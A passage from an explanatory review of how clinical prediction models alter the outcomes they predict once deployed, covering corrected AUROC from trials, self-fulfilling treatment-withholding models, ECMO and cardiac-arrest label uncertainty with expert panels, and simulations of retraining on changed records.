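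Correcting the AUROC also requires knowing the programme's effect on patients far above the threshold, such as those at 60% risk. The estimate of 2.5 points for all enrolled patients came from a different method, which compared the change after launch among patients above the threshold with the change among those below it. The two estimates are close, which is mildly reassuring, but the results for deaths differed. The programme seemed to reduce deaths by 0.7 points near the threshold, while there was no sign of a reduction across all enrolled patients.

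The comparison also needs a stable threshold. At Duke University's hospitals, staff could help about a quarter of discharged patients, so the threshold was set to flag the top 25%. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* explains that the software accepted only fixed thresholds, which staff had to keep checking in case the distribution of scores shifted. When a hospital moves its threshold, patients with the same score get different care before and after the change. If it moves the threshold or updates the model in response to earlier patients' results, one patient's treatment can also affect whether a later patient is treated.

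Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, adapt the method to such changes. They calculate how far each patient would have been from the threshold under every version of the model and threshold used so far, then compare patients whose scores are similar across all versions. They tested this on a simulated heart-disease programme with room for 30% of patients, in which the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. They estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, close to the true 24.7. The method requires the hospital to have kept every old version of its model, and the estimate still applies only to patients near the threshold.

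### Using both arms of a trial

A trial's control group gives an unbiased AUROC for untreated outcomes, but at the cost of ignoring the treated patients. Chen and colleagues studied how to include them. The simplest way is to calculate AUROC separately in the two groups and average the results, weighted by group size. They define the bias of this average as the truth minus the estimate, the reverse of the usual convention, so a positive bias means that the average is too low:

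bias = *αδ* − *βσ*

*α* = *πτ*(1 − *μ*₀ − *μ*₁) ÷ [*μ*₁(1 − *μ*₁)]

*β* = *π* ÷ [*μ*₁(1 − *μ*₁)]

Here *π* is the share of patients assigned to treatment, and *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the readmission rates without and with treatment. The average treatment effect *τ* is *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, which is negative if the programme prevents readmissions. *δ* is the model's true AUROC minus 0.5. *σ* is the covariance between the treatment's effect on each patient and the rank of that patient's score, and is negative if patients with the highest scores benefit most.

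Suppose the imaginary hospital assigns half its patients to calls, which halve the flagged patients' risk and do nothing for the others. The readmission rate is 8.5% without calls and 6.5% with them. AUROC is 0.703 in the control group and 0.611 in the treated group. The average, 0.657, is 0.046 lower than the model's AUROC without calls. In the formula, *αδ* is −0.028 and *βσ* is −0.074, so *αδ* − *βσ* is also 0.046.

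The two terms have opposite effects. If calls lowered everyone's risk by two percentage points, *σ* would be zero and the AUROC in the treated group would rise to 0.76. The calls would prevent two-fifths of the readmissions among unflagged patients (from 5% to 3%) but only a twentieth of those among flagged patients (from 40% to 38%), which would make the groups easier to tell apart. Prevention therefore makes a model look worse only if enough of it happens among high-scoring patients, as it does when only they get the programme.

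The model with the higher average can also be the worse one. If model 1 has the higher average, this happens when its lead is smaller than *β*(*σ*₁ − *σ*₂). The theorem as printed has the inequality the other way round and *δ* in place of *σ*, but the proof derives the condition given here, which also follows from the bias formula. In the earlier comparison of two models, suppose the calls halve the risk of the patients at 40% and do nothing for anyone else. In a trial with equal groups, the better model would average 0.60 and the worse model 0.63. The worse model's lead of 0.031 is below the limit of 0.058, so the hospital would wrongly reject the model that finds the patients whom calls can help.

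Chen and colleagues correct the treated group's AUROC by reweighting its patients in two ways. One uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk of readmission without treatment. A patient with an estimated risk of 40% counts as 0.4 of a readmission and 0.6 of a non-readmission, whether or not they were readmitted.

The other correction starts from the treated patients' real outcomes and removes the estimated effect of treatment. If 20 of the 100 flagged patients were readmitted, and the calls lowered each patient's risk by 20 percentage points, it adds 20 readmissions and subtracts 20 non-readmissions, which again gives a total of 40 readmissions. The final method averages the two corrected AUROCs, then combines the result with the AUROC from the control group. Both corrections depend on estimates that can be wrong. If the evaluator estimated the flagged patients' untreated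 risk at 30%, the first correction would give an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.70.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets:

- **Synthetic patients.** They generated 100,000 patients and drew samples of 200 to evaluate 65 models. The true risks and effects were known, so the researchers could add as much error to the estimates as they liked. With small errors, the method was more accurate than the control group alone or the simple average for every model. With large errors it still beat the control group for most models, but it beat the simple average only for models with a true AUROC of about 0.7 or more.
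- **Urinary infections.** In 15,806 cases, a laboratory had tested the bacteria against two antibiotics. The researchers assigned one antibiotic to each patient at random and hid the result for the other. They then ranked 31 models of antibiotic resistance. The new method ranked them better than the control group alone in samples of up to 1,000, while the simple average ranked them worse.
- **Michigan's readmission trial.** Of 1,518 patients, the hospital assigned 876 to phone calls and 642 to none. It wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model was better than the LACE index that it already used.

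The researchers used the Michigan data to measure how many patients a trial would need for an 80% chance of showing that Epic's model was better. With the control group alone, the trial needed more than 1,000 patients, 423 of them controls. It needed about 500 with the simple average and 200 with the new method.

The last figure warrants caution. Even if all 200 patients had been controls, the standard method would have had fewer than half the controls it needed, so the extra precision must come partly from replacing patients' yes-or-no outcomes with estimated risks. In a sample of 200, the evaluator would have to estimate those risks from about 85 controls, of whom about 16 were readmitted. Errors in the estimates could favour one model over the other and make the result look more certain than it is. Chen and colleagues report how often each method detects an improvement, but not how often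 it would falsely detect one when the two models are equally good.

The trial is also a weak test of whether the method removes bias, because the calls had little effect. Readmissions were two percentage points lower with the calls, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about six points to an increase of about two. The urinary-infection results are better evidence because the true ranking was known. A hospital with a few hundred trial patients could reasonably report the new estimate next to the one from its control group, and distrust the new estimate if the two differ widely.

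### Accurate predictions in a programme that does little

A hospital could know its model's exact AUROC for untreated outcomes and still not know whether its programme helps patients. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the path from score to outcome into steps: whether the clinician considers the model's recommendation, what the clinician decides, and whether the patient receives the treatment. In a readmission programme, a case manager may not look at the flag, may decide against a referral, or may refer a patient who never answers the phone.

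| What happens to the 100 flagged patients | Readmissions prevented | Recorded PPV | PPV for untreated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All get a call that halves their risk | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Case managers refer 80 and reach 60, and the call halves the risk of those 60 | 12 | 28% | 40% |
| All get a call that has no effect | 0 | 40% | 40% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but its recorded PPV is highest where the programme has no effect. The second row assumes that the 60 patients reached have average risk. Yang and colleagues show that the benefit depends on which patients are treated as well as how many. In their example, clinicians follow 70% of recommendations to treat, and treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points in half of the patients but does nothing for the other half. If clinicians follow 90% of recommendations in the half that benefits and 50% in the other, the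 overall rate of bad outcomes is 4 percentage points lower than if those two rates are reversed.

Records of who received treatment do not show what the model contributed, either. Suppose that case managers would have called 40 of the 60 patients in the second row without seeing a flag. The programme prevents 12 readmissions, but the model accounts for only the 20 extra calls, which prevent 4. A log showing that the flag appeared on screen would not be enough, because the case manager may have ignored it. The hospital has to randomise which patients get a call to measure the programme's effect, and randomise whether case managers see the flag to measure the model's contribution.

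## Predictions that lead to treatment being withheld

When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors often reserve it for people who are likely to do well, whereas a readmission programme gives extra help to the patients with the worst predictions. For example, an intensive care unit that runs short of ventilators in a pandemic may give them to the patients a model predicts are most likely to survive. If ventilation would have saved some of the others, withholding it leads to deaths that match the model's predictions, which can raise its measured accuracy.

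Some cancer scores help doctors decide when to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid burdening patients who have a poor outlook with treatment the doctors expect to be futile.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

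In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, experts advise it to treat fewer people. The centre decides to keep radiotherapy for those expected to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer qualify, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

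Suppose there are 500 patients in each group. Six-month survival is 70% for slow-growing tumours, with or without treatment. For fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with treatment and 25% without.

| Policy | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | Total alive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 350 | 200 | 550 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 350 | 125 | 475 | 0.73 |
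| Treat only fast-growing tumours | 350 | 200 | 550 | 0.65 |

The new policy causes 75 more deaths and raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.73. The model predicts survival, so its sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, which rises from 64% to 74%. Its specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing tumours, which rises from 67% to 71%. A centre that compared the AUROC before and after launch would conclude that the model was working better.

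The policy in the last row would spare just as many patients the side effects without causing any extra deaths, but its AUROC is lower. The new policy would still lead to the 75 deaths if radiotherapy helped patients with slow-growing tumours, because those patients keep their treatment and their survival stays at 70%.

### What a change in AUROC says about harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a policy of treating everyone whose predicted chance of an outcome is above a threshold. They call the model harmful to a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. By this definition, a self-fulfilling model can be beneficial or change nothing.

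With only two groups, the AUROC depends on the gap between their outcome rates. Let *h* be the rate in the group with the higher score, *l* the rate in the other group, *q* the share of patients in the higher-scoring group and *p* the overall rate. Then:

AUROC = 0.5 + *q*(1 − *q*)(*h* − *l*) ÷ [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

In the radiotherapy example, withholding treatment lowers *l* from 40% to 25% and leaves *h* at 70%, so the gap grows from 30 to 45 percentage points. The overall rate *p* also changes, but van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when one group's rate changes, sensitivity and specificity rise or fall together, so a wider gap always means a higher AUROC.

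The model is certain to be self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. This happens when a model predicts survival and doctors reserve a life-prolonging treatment for patients with high scores. The AUROC is certain to fall if treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely in both groups, as when nurses call patients at high risk of readmission.

A model harms a group of patients if the new treatment policy based on it withdraws a treatment that helps the group or introduces one that hurts it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on historical records, so a high AUROC in an earlier validation study does not rule out harm.

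The two sets of conditions combine into a table for judging a deployment by who gets the treatment now, who got it before, and whether the AUROC rose or fell.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Patients likely to do badly lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Patients likely to do well gain it | Benefit | Harm |
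| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

Judging whether a model helped patients from a change in its AUROC requires knowing who was treated before launch. Suppose two hospitals each have 500 patients at high risk of a heart attack and 500 at low risk. A preventive drug cuts the heart attack rate from 30% to 20% in the high-risk group and from 10% to 5% in the low-risk group. Both hospitals start using a model to give the drug only to high-risk patients, and their records after launch are identical, with an AUROC of 0.60. At the hospital that had been giving the drug to everyone, the AUROC was 0.67 before launch, and patients now have 25 more heart attacks. At the hospital that had been giving it to no one, the AUROC was 0.66, and patients now have 50 fewer.

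Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. Monitoring predictive performance could not reveal the difference between these two hospitals.

### How far the table applies

The proofs rest on three main assumptions: the model uses one feature with two possible values, such as fast or slow growth; the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one; and the mix of patients is the same before and after the model's launch.

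The second assumption will often fail in real hospitals, because doctors rarely treat all patients alike. If they had already been withholding radiotherapy from the frailest patients, the table would not strictly apply. The third assumption can easily fail too. If the share of slow-growing tumours rose from 50% to 70% while everyone continued to receive radiotherapy, the AUROC would fall from 0.65 to 0.63. An evaluator who believed the centre had adopted the model's policy would then wrongly conclude from the table's first row that the policy was beneficial.

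Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUROC and patients' outcomes for about 4,600 combinations of settings to see whether harm could go unnoticed under ordinary conditions. In the settings listed in the paper's 2023 preprint, the feature was present in 20% or 50% of patients, and treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome in one group by a factor between 0.4 and 2.5. The effect in the other group could be the same, stronger, weaker or in the opposite direction.

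The table was correct for every combination. Some harmful deployments raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. The radiotherapy example, where treatment doubles the odds of survival, is well within the range. When treatment helped one group and hurt the other, the AUROC could rise or fall. The experiment shows that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible with moderate treatment effects, but it cannot show how common they are in hospitals because the researchers chose the settings.

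A hospital with access to its own data can check more directly by comparing survival before and after the model's launch in the group of patients who lost the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes in care can distort this comparison, and they recommend a cluster-randomised trial. Their table is meant for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation.

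### Why perfect calibration can mean that nothing changed

Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both on historical records and after launch, it has not changed either group's outcome rate.

If the model was calibrated before launch, its prediction for each group equals the group's outcome rate under the earlier policy. After launch, that rate changes as follows:

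change in outcome rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment

Doctors go from treating all patients with fast-growing tumours to treating none. Treatment raises survival in this group by 15 percentage points, so survival falls from 40% to 25%, but the model still predicts 40%. The model stays calibrated only if, in every group, doctors treat the same share of patients as before or treatment has no effect on the outcome.

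Calibration can therefore show harm that the AUROC does not. The centre expected 200 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours and had 125. The direction of the error also matters: fewer survivors than predicted after a group loses a treatment suggests harm, while fewer readmissions than predicted after a group gains one suggests benefit. A gap is only a reason to investigate, because a change in the patients or in their other care could also cause it.

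A model calibrated both before and after launch can still be useful for treatment decisions if the predicted outcome is not the only one that matters, in which case Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a model is useless. If the centre had used its predictions to treat only fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same in both groups and the model would have remained calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

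### Refusing ECMO at a predicted survival of 9%

Updating a harmful model can restore its calibration without undoing the harm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. ECMO needs many staff and can cause serious complications, so in their hypothetical example doctors do not offer it to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The loop has three stages:

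1. Developers train a model on records from 2015 to 2020. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, it predicts a 9% chance of survival.
2. From 2020 to 2025, doctors follow the rule and refuse ECMO to such patients, who die.
3. Developers retrain the model on the new records. It now predicts a survival of 0%, and doctors go on refusing.

The retrained model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that none of these patients will survive and none do. This is consistent with the calibration theorem, because doctors followed the same policy in the last two periods. A comparison with 2015–20, before the model was in use, would reveal the harm.

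ECMO technology might also improve in the meantime. If the newest machines could save 20% of transplant patients, nobody would find out, because no transplant patient would be on one. Inverse probability weighting cannot help, for the same reason.

The original 9% survival figure was a poor basis for refusing ECMO anyway, because it combined treated and untreated patients. The early records might have held 100 such patients, 50 of whom had received ECMO but were otherwise similar to the rest. If 9 of the treated patients survived and none of the others did, ECMO saved 18% of those who had it. If 5 treated and 4 untreated patients survived, it made almost no difference. The model predicts 9% survival in both cases, and clinicians following the rule would withhold ECMO from everyone. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for a patient at high risk of death from end-stage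 heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, while a stem-cell recipient at equally high risk might still benefit.

Like Sperrin and colleagues, they favour models that predict survival under each treatment option, in this case with and without ECMO. Reliable predictions require data from randomised trials, or records that include the reasons doctors chose ECMO for some patients and not others.

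### Patients who die before anyone knows whether they would wake

The same problem appears in real data on people in a coma after cardiac arrest, although there doctors made the forecasts that shaped the records. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) reports that more than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and about 70% die there. If doctors believe that a comatose patient will never wake, the family usually chooses to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right.

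Doctors sometimes withdraw life-sustaining treatment early. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) found that a quarter of withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) examines how to train and evaluate a model on such records. Its data cover 2,497 adults treated at one American medical centre between 2010 and July 2022.

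| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Woke and survived to discharge | 726 | 29% |
| Left hospital still unresponsive, or progressed to brain death | 342 | 14% |
| Died after withdrawal of life support | 867 | 35% |
| Died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest | 562 | 23% |

The researchers treat the outcome as known for the 1,068 patients in the first two rows and as uncertain for the other 1,429. They count deaths from organ failure as uncertain because doctors may have limited those patients' care too, for example by not offering dialysis. The records alone provide little evidence of how many of the 1,429 could have recovered with full treatment. The answer ranges from 29% if none of them could have to 86% if all of them could have.

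Most earlier research assumed that patients who died after doctors withheld treatment could not have recovered. A model trained on that assumption partly learns when doctors tend to withhold treatment. If doctors then withhold treatment because the model predicts a poor outcome, the resulting deaths make its predictions appear correct.

### Asking experts what would have happened

To narrow the range, Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 international experts to review the uncertain cases. Groups of three or four met by video for an hour at a time and saw a structured summary of each case, the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. They could ask for further details from the patient's record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers, ranging from no chance to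 more than 50%. The project took 1,032 hours of experts' time and produced 4,381 estimates.

The researchers focused on a 1% chance of recovery, a threshold that medical professionals in an earlier international survey had considered clinically relevant. All the experts put the patient's chance at or below 1% in 36% of cases, and all put it above 1% in 16%. In the remaining 48%, they disagreed about whether it was above 1%. In 86% of all cases, every expert put the chance below 10%.

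At least one expert therefore saw some prospect of recovery in 64% of the uncertain cases. This does not mean that 64% would have recovered, and the figure rises with the number of experts who review each case. If each expert independently had a 30% chance of giving an estimate above 1%, at least one of three experts would do so in 66% of cases.

### Ten models with the same AUROC

Schoeffer and colleagues used estimates from the same panel to show how much the handling of uncertain cases matters. They trained ten models on a similar group of 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after withdrawal of life support. The models differed only in how the researchers handled those deaths. All ten had an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 among patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for patients who had died after withdrawal differed widely.

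| How training handled deaths after withdrawal | Share of these patients with a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Counted as having had no chance | 52% |
| Left out | 30% |
| Given the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 23% |
| Given each expert's estimate | 7% |
| Given the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.6% |

For 323 patients (about one in five), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic estimates predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied outcomes from similar patients predicted under 5%. For another patient, the two predictions were reversed.

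If doctors withdrew life support whenever the predicted chance was 1% or less, they would withdraw it from about half of these patients using the model in the first row and from almost none using the model in the last row. A hospital that compared the models by AUROC would have no reason to prefer either.

### Fitting the experts or fitting the known outcomes

Shen and colleagues made this choice adjustable. They trained a neural network to minimise:

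error on known outcomes + *λ* × average of (predicted chance − experts' average)²

The second term covers only the uncertain patients. When *λ* is zero, the experts' predictions have no effect on the model, and a larger *λ* pulls the model's predictions towards theirs. The researchers could also give extra weight to patients who were known to have done badly. They tried 42 combinations of the two settings and compared the networks with more conventional models, including sets of decision trees.

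For patients with known outcomes, they report the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). A lower Brier score is better. For patients whose outcomes are uncertain, they report how far the predictions were from the experts' average.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, uncertain patients |
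|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 41 points |
| Decision trees, with experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUROC is almost the same for all three neural networks because lowering every patient's predicted chance of recovery mostly preserves their ranking. The probabilities, however, change a great deal. Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting a 68% chance for each of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. Both networks that took the experts into account scored worse.

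The experts are only partly responsible for the low predictions. In the last network, the researchers also counted each known poor outcome 32 times, which lowered the apparent recovery rate during training to 6%. That network gave very low chances of recovery even to patients whom every expert had placed above 1%. Most of the experts' estimates were 1% or lower, so a model can come close to them on average by predicting almost no chance of recovery for nearly everyone.

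Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two groups and leave the choice to whoever builds the model. Some of that trade-off arises because they score the groups separately, although when a patient arrives, nobody knows which group they will end up in. If 100 patients look identical to the model and divide in the same proportions as the cohort, 43 will have a known outcome, of whom 29 recover, and the other 57 will die with an uncertain outcome. If the experts are right that the average chance of recovery among those 57 was, say, 5%, about 3 of them would have recovered. The best prediction for all 100 is then 32%, which looks much too low for the 43 and much too high for the 57. A model that suits the deployment population should therefore look mediocre on both measures, as the decision trees trained with experts' averages do.

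The model's inputs may also reflect doctors' forecasts. One input is whether the patient had cardiac catheterisation, which 41% of those who recovered had received, compared with 13% of the uncertain patients. Part of the difference is probably due to the cause of the arrest, but doctors may also have been reluctant to catheterise people they expected to die. If so, the model would learn from that reluctance, much as Epic's first sepsis model could learn from antibiotic orders.

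### How far to trust the experts

Elmer and colleagues tested the panel by showing experts 34 cases a second time, at least a year after the first, without telling them the cases were repeats. The typical expert gave the same answer again, and most of the others moved by only one category. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, hiding the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was the highest category, a chance of recovery above 50%, and no expert put any of them below 25%.

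These results show that the experts were consistent and could recognise patients who were going to do well, but they are weaker evidence about the difficult cases. The hidden patients' summaries ran up to their discharge from hospital, which may have made recovery easy to spot. The researchers did not run a similar test with patients known to have done badly, so they could not check whether the experts were too optimistic about such patients. The results also cannot show whether a patient the experts gave a 5% chance really had a 5% chance or a 1% chance.

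Several factors could have made the estimates too low. The experts knew that the uncertain patients had died and how. They had also trained in a field where a death after withdrawal looks like proof of a correct forecast, so they may share the pessimism that the study set out to measure. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did, perhaps because they were defending familiar practice or because the outsiders were less sure of themselves. The seven-category scale may have had the opposite effect, by leading some experts to use its upper half more than they otherwise would.

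The choice of number for each category seems to matter less. Shen and colleagues generally used the top of each range, so "more than 1% and up to 5%" became 5%. When they recalculated the distances using the bottom or middle instead, the models that used the experts' estimates were still far closer to those estimates than the models that did not.

The estimates show that it is unsafe to count every withdrawal as a hopeless case. But they are too uncertain to support a rule that withdraws life support below a predicted chance of 1%, because the experts disagreed about that threshold in almost half of the cases. They also do not show that particular withdrawals were wrong. Elmer and colleagues stress that a family can reasonably choose to stop treatment even when recovery is possible, for instance because the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability.

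Observed outcomes would be better evidence than opinions. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) studied patients at several centres who did not have life support withdrawn. But if doctors at the same centres withdraw it from others, the remaining patients are a selected group. Some countries avoid this problem because law or custom rules out withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues warn that even there, doctors may treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die.

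## Intensive-care models retrained on records they have changed

Prediction models lose accuracy as patients and treatments change, and hospitals usually respond by retraining them on recent records. Once a model has been in use, those records include the effects of its alerts. In the ECMO example, retraining on such records confirmed a harmful prediction. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulates the opposite case, in which alerts prevent some of the deaths that an intensive-care model predicts.

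Some researchers call a recorded outcome a label inversion if a model's use has changed it. For example, a model flags a patient as likely to die, doctors step in and the patient lives, so the record pairs dangerous vital signs with survival. Doctors can produce the same mismatch without a model. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* gives the example of a doctor who prevents a kidney injury by giving extra fluids to a high-risk patient. The patient's history is then treated as if the patient had not been at risk, and neither internal nor external validation can detect the bias.

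### What the simulations changed

Vaid and colleagues used records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions to Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. No doctor saw an alert, so the researchers simulated the alerts' effects by changing some of the recorded outcomes. The effective intervention rate is the share of correct alerts that lead doctors to prevent the outcome. If 100 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them, a rate of 5% changes four or five of those deaths to survivals in the records.

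To simulate retraining, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten equal periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period, applied it to the next, changed outcomes in that period, then retrained the model and repeated the process. Each time they reset the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths, so any loss of accuracy appeared as lower specificity, meaning more false alarms. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, one retraining reduced AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%.

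They also simulated training a new model after a different one had been in use. At Mount Sinai, the existing model predicted acute kidney injury and the new one predicted death. Preventing a kidney injury may also prevent a death that would have followed it, so the researchers relabeled some deaths within 72 hours of a kidney injury as survivals before training the new model.

| | No effect | 5% of correct alerts prevent the outcome | 50% prevent it |
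|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, average specificity over all periods | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| New model built after the kidney model, specificity | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| New model built after the kidney model, average precision | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

These figures come from the 2022 preprint. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the ranges from the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, where specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% for the new model. These percentages are relative. For example, the preprint's fall from 44% to 27% is 17 percentage points, or 39% of the original specificity.

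### The 1% of survivors turned into deaths

For the main results of the retraining simulation, Vaid and colleagues also changed the recorded outcome of 1% of true negatives (unflagged patients who survived) to death, because doctors may neglect a patient whom a model has wrongly cleared. They kept this share at 1% whatever the effective intervention rate.

Even one per cent matters because survivors far outnumber deaths. At Mount Sinai, the training half of the data contained 1,074 deaths, and the models made predictions for 23,053 patients in the other half, which suggests a death rate of about 5%. The rate in the Boston data may have been higher, since average precision there was 0.38 before any changes.

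The table below shows the effect of both changes on 10,000 imaginary patients at three death rates, with the same model throughout. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve among survivors and another among patients who die, with an AUROC of 0.82, and it resets the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths.

| Death rate | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths turned into survivals | 23 | 45 | 90 |
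| Survivals turned into deaths | 48 | 45 | 40 |
| Specificity on the original records | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Specificity after averting deaths only | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Specificity after both changes | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| AUROC after both changes | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Averting 5% of the correctly predicted deaths lowers specificity by about 1 percentage point, and the neglect rule lowers it by a further 4 to 16 points. At a death rate of 10%, the threshold can miss at most 100 of the 1,000 recorded deaths. The 45 added deaths all have low scores, so the threshold must drop a long way to stay within that limit, and many more survivors then trigger false alarms.

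At a death rate of 5%, the simulated alert also causes about twice as many deaths as it prevents. The result that Vaid and colleagues attribute to a helpful but little-used model may therefore come from a model that a hospital should switch off.

Vaid and colleagues' results suggest that something other than averted deaths caused much of the loss of specificity. Raising the effective intervention rate from zero to 5% lowered average specificity by 12 points. Raising it from 5% to 50%, which averts ten times as many deaths, lowered specificity by only 7 more. They write that retraining damages a model even without neglect. That is plausible at high intervention rates, because in the calculation above, averting half of the correctly predicted deaths lowers specificity to 36% without any neglect. But the figures they highlight for the 5% rate include the effect of the neglect rule.

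The kidney simulation applied the rule only to patients whose kidney injury the model had missed. Even if half of the 23,053 patients had a kidney injury, the rule would add only about 12 deaths. The 5% rate removed 18 of the 1,074 deaths. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the two changes together would lower specificity by about 2 points, but the reported drop was 5. Chance could explain the other 3 points, because the threshold depends on the roughly 100 patients with the lowest scores among those who died.

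### A worse model or a changed test

All the loss in the imaginary example comes from changed test labels. Ansari and colleagues showed the same effect with a published model that predicts from health records. They kept the model fixed and changed patients' outcomes in the data as if alerts had led to successful treatment. AUROC fell substantially as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective.

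Vaid and colleagues tested each retrained model on records that still contained the changed outcomes, so their figures combine the effect of retraining on the model with the effect of the changed labels on the test. The changed test labels alone could account for about 0.02 of the 0.08 fall in AUROC after one retraining if 20% of patients died, and nearly 0.06 if 5% did. The researchers still had the original outcomes, which a hospital would not, and could have separated the two effects by scoring every retrained model against them.

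Retraining can still do real harm, especially when alerts work well. Suppose the threshold is a 5% risk of death and doctors prevent half of the deaths among flagged patients. A flagged patient with an untreated risk of 8% now has a recorded risk of 4%, while an unflagged patient's risk stays at 4.5%. A model trained on these records will rank the unflagged patient as higher risk, and doctors may treat the wrong patient. If doctors prevent only 5% of the deaths, the flagged patient's recorded risk is 7.6%, and the model still ranks the two correctly. Only patients very close to the threshold are then ranked in the wrong order.

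### Two models for one patient

Vaid and colleagues also simulated running the kidney and death models together. In the simulation, doctors act on the two predictions in random order. Acting on one changes the patient's condition, so the researchers count the other as invalid. The relevant rate is how often doctors act on a prediction, whether or not doing so helps the patient.

When doctors acted on 10% of predictions, 118 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 of the death predictions became invalid. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. This 50-fold rise for a 7.5-fold increase in use is closer to quadratic growth than to the exponential growth Vaid and colleagues describe. One would expect quadratic growth if the problem arises only when doctors act on two predictions for the same patient.

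At the 75% rate, "effective accuracy" fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. Nearly all of the fall comes from counting every invalid prediction as wrong. With 25% of the kidney predictions invalid, that rule alone lowers 45% to 34%. An invalid prediction may still be correct, since a patient who has received fluids for a kidney warning may be just as likely to die as before. So the simulation shows how often two models could interfere with each other, but not how often the second prediction would have been mistaken.

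Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating all of a patient's predictions whenever treatment changes. This takes little work if the new measurements are already in the record, but otherwise staff have to collect them. They also suggest predicting over a shorter period, such as 12 hours instead of three days, which leaves less time for staff to act on another model's advice. But fewer patients have the outcome in a shorter period, which makes the model harder to train.

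### Where repeated retraining leads

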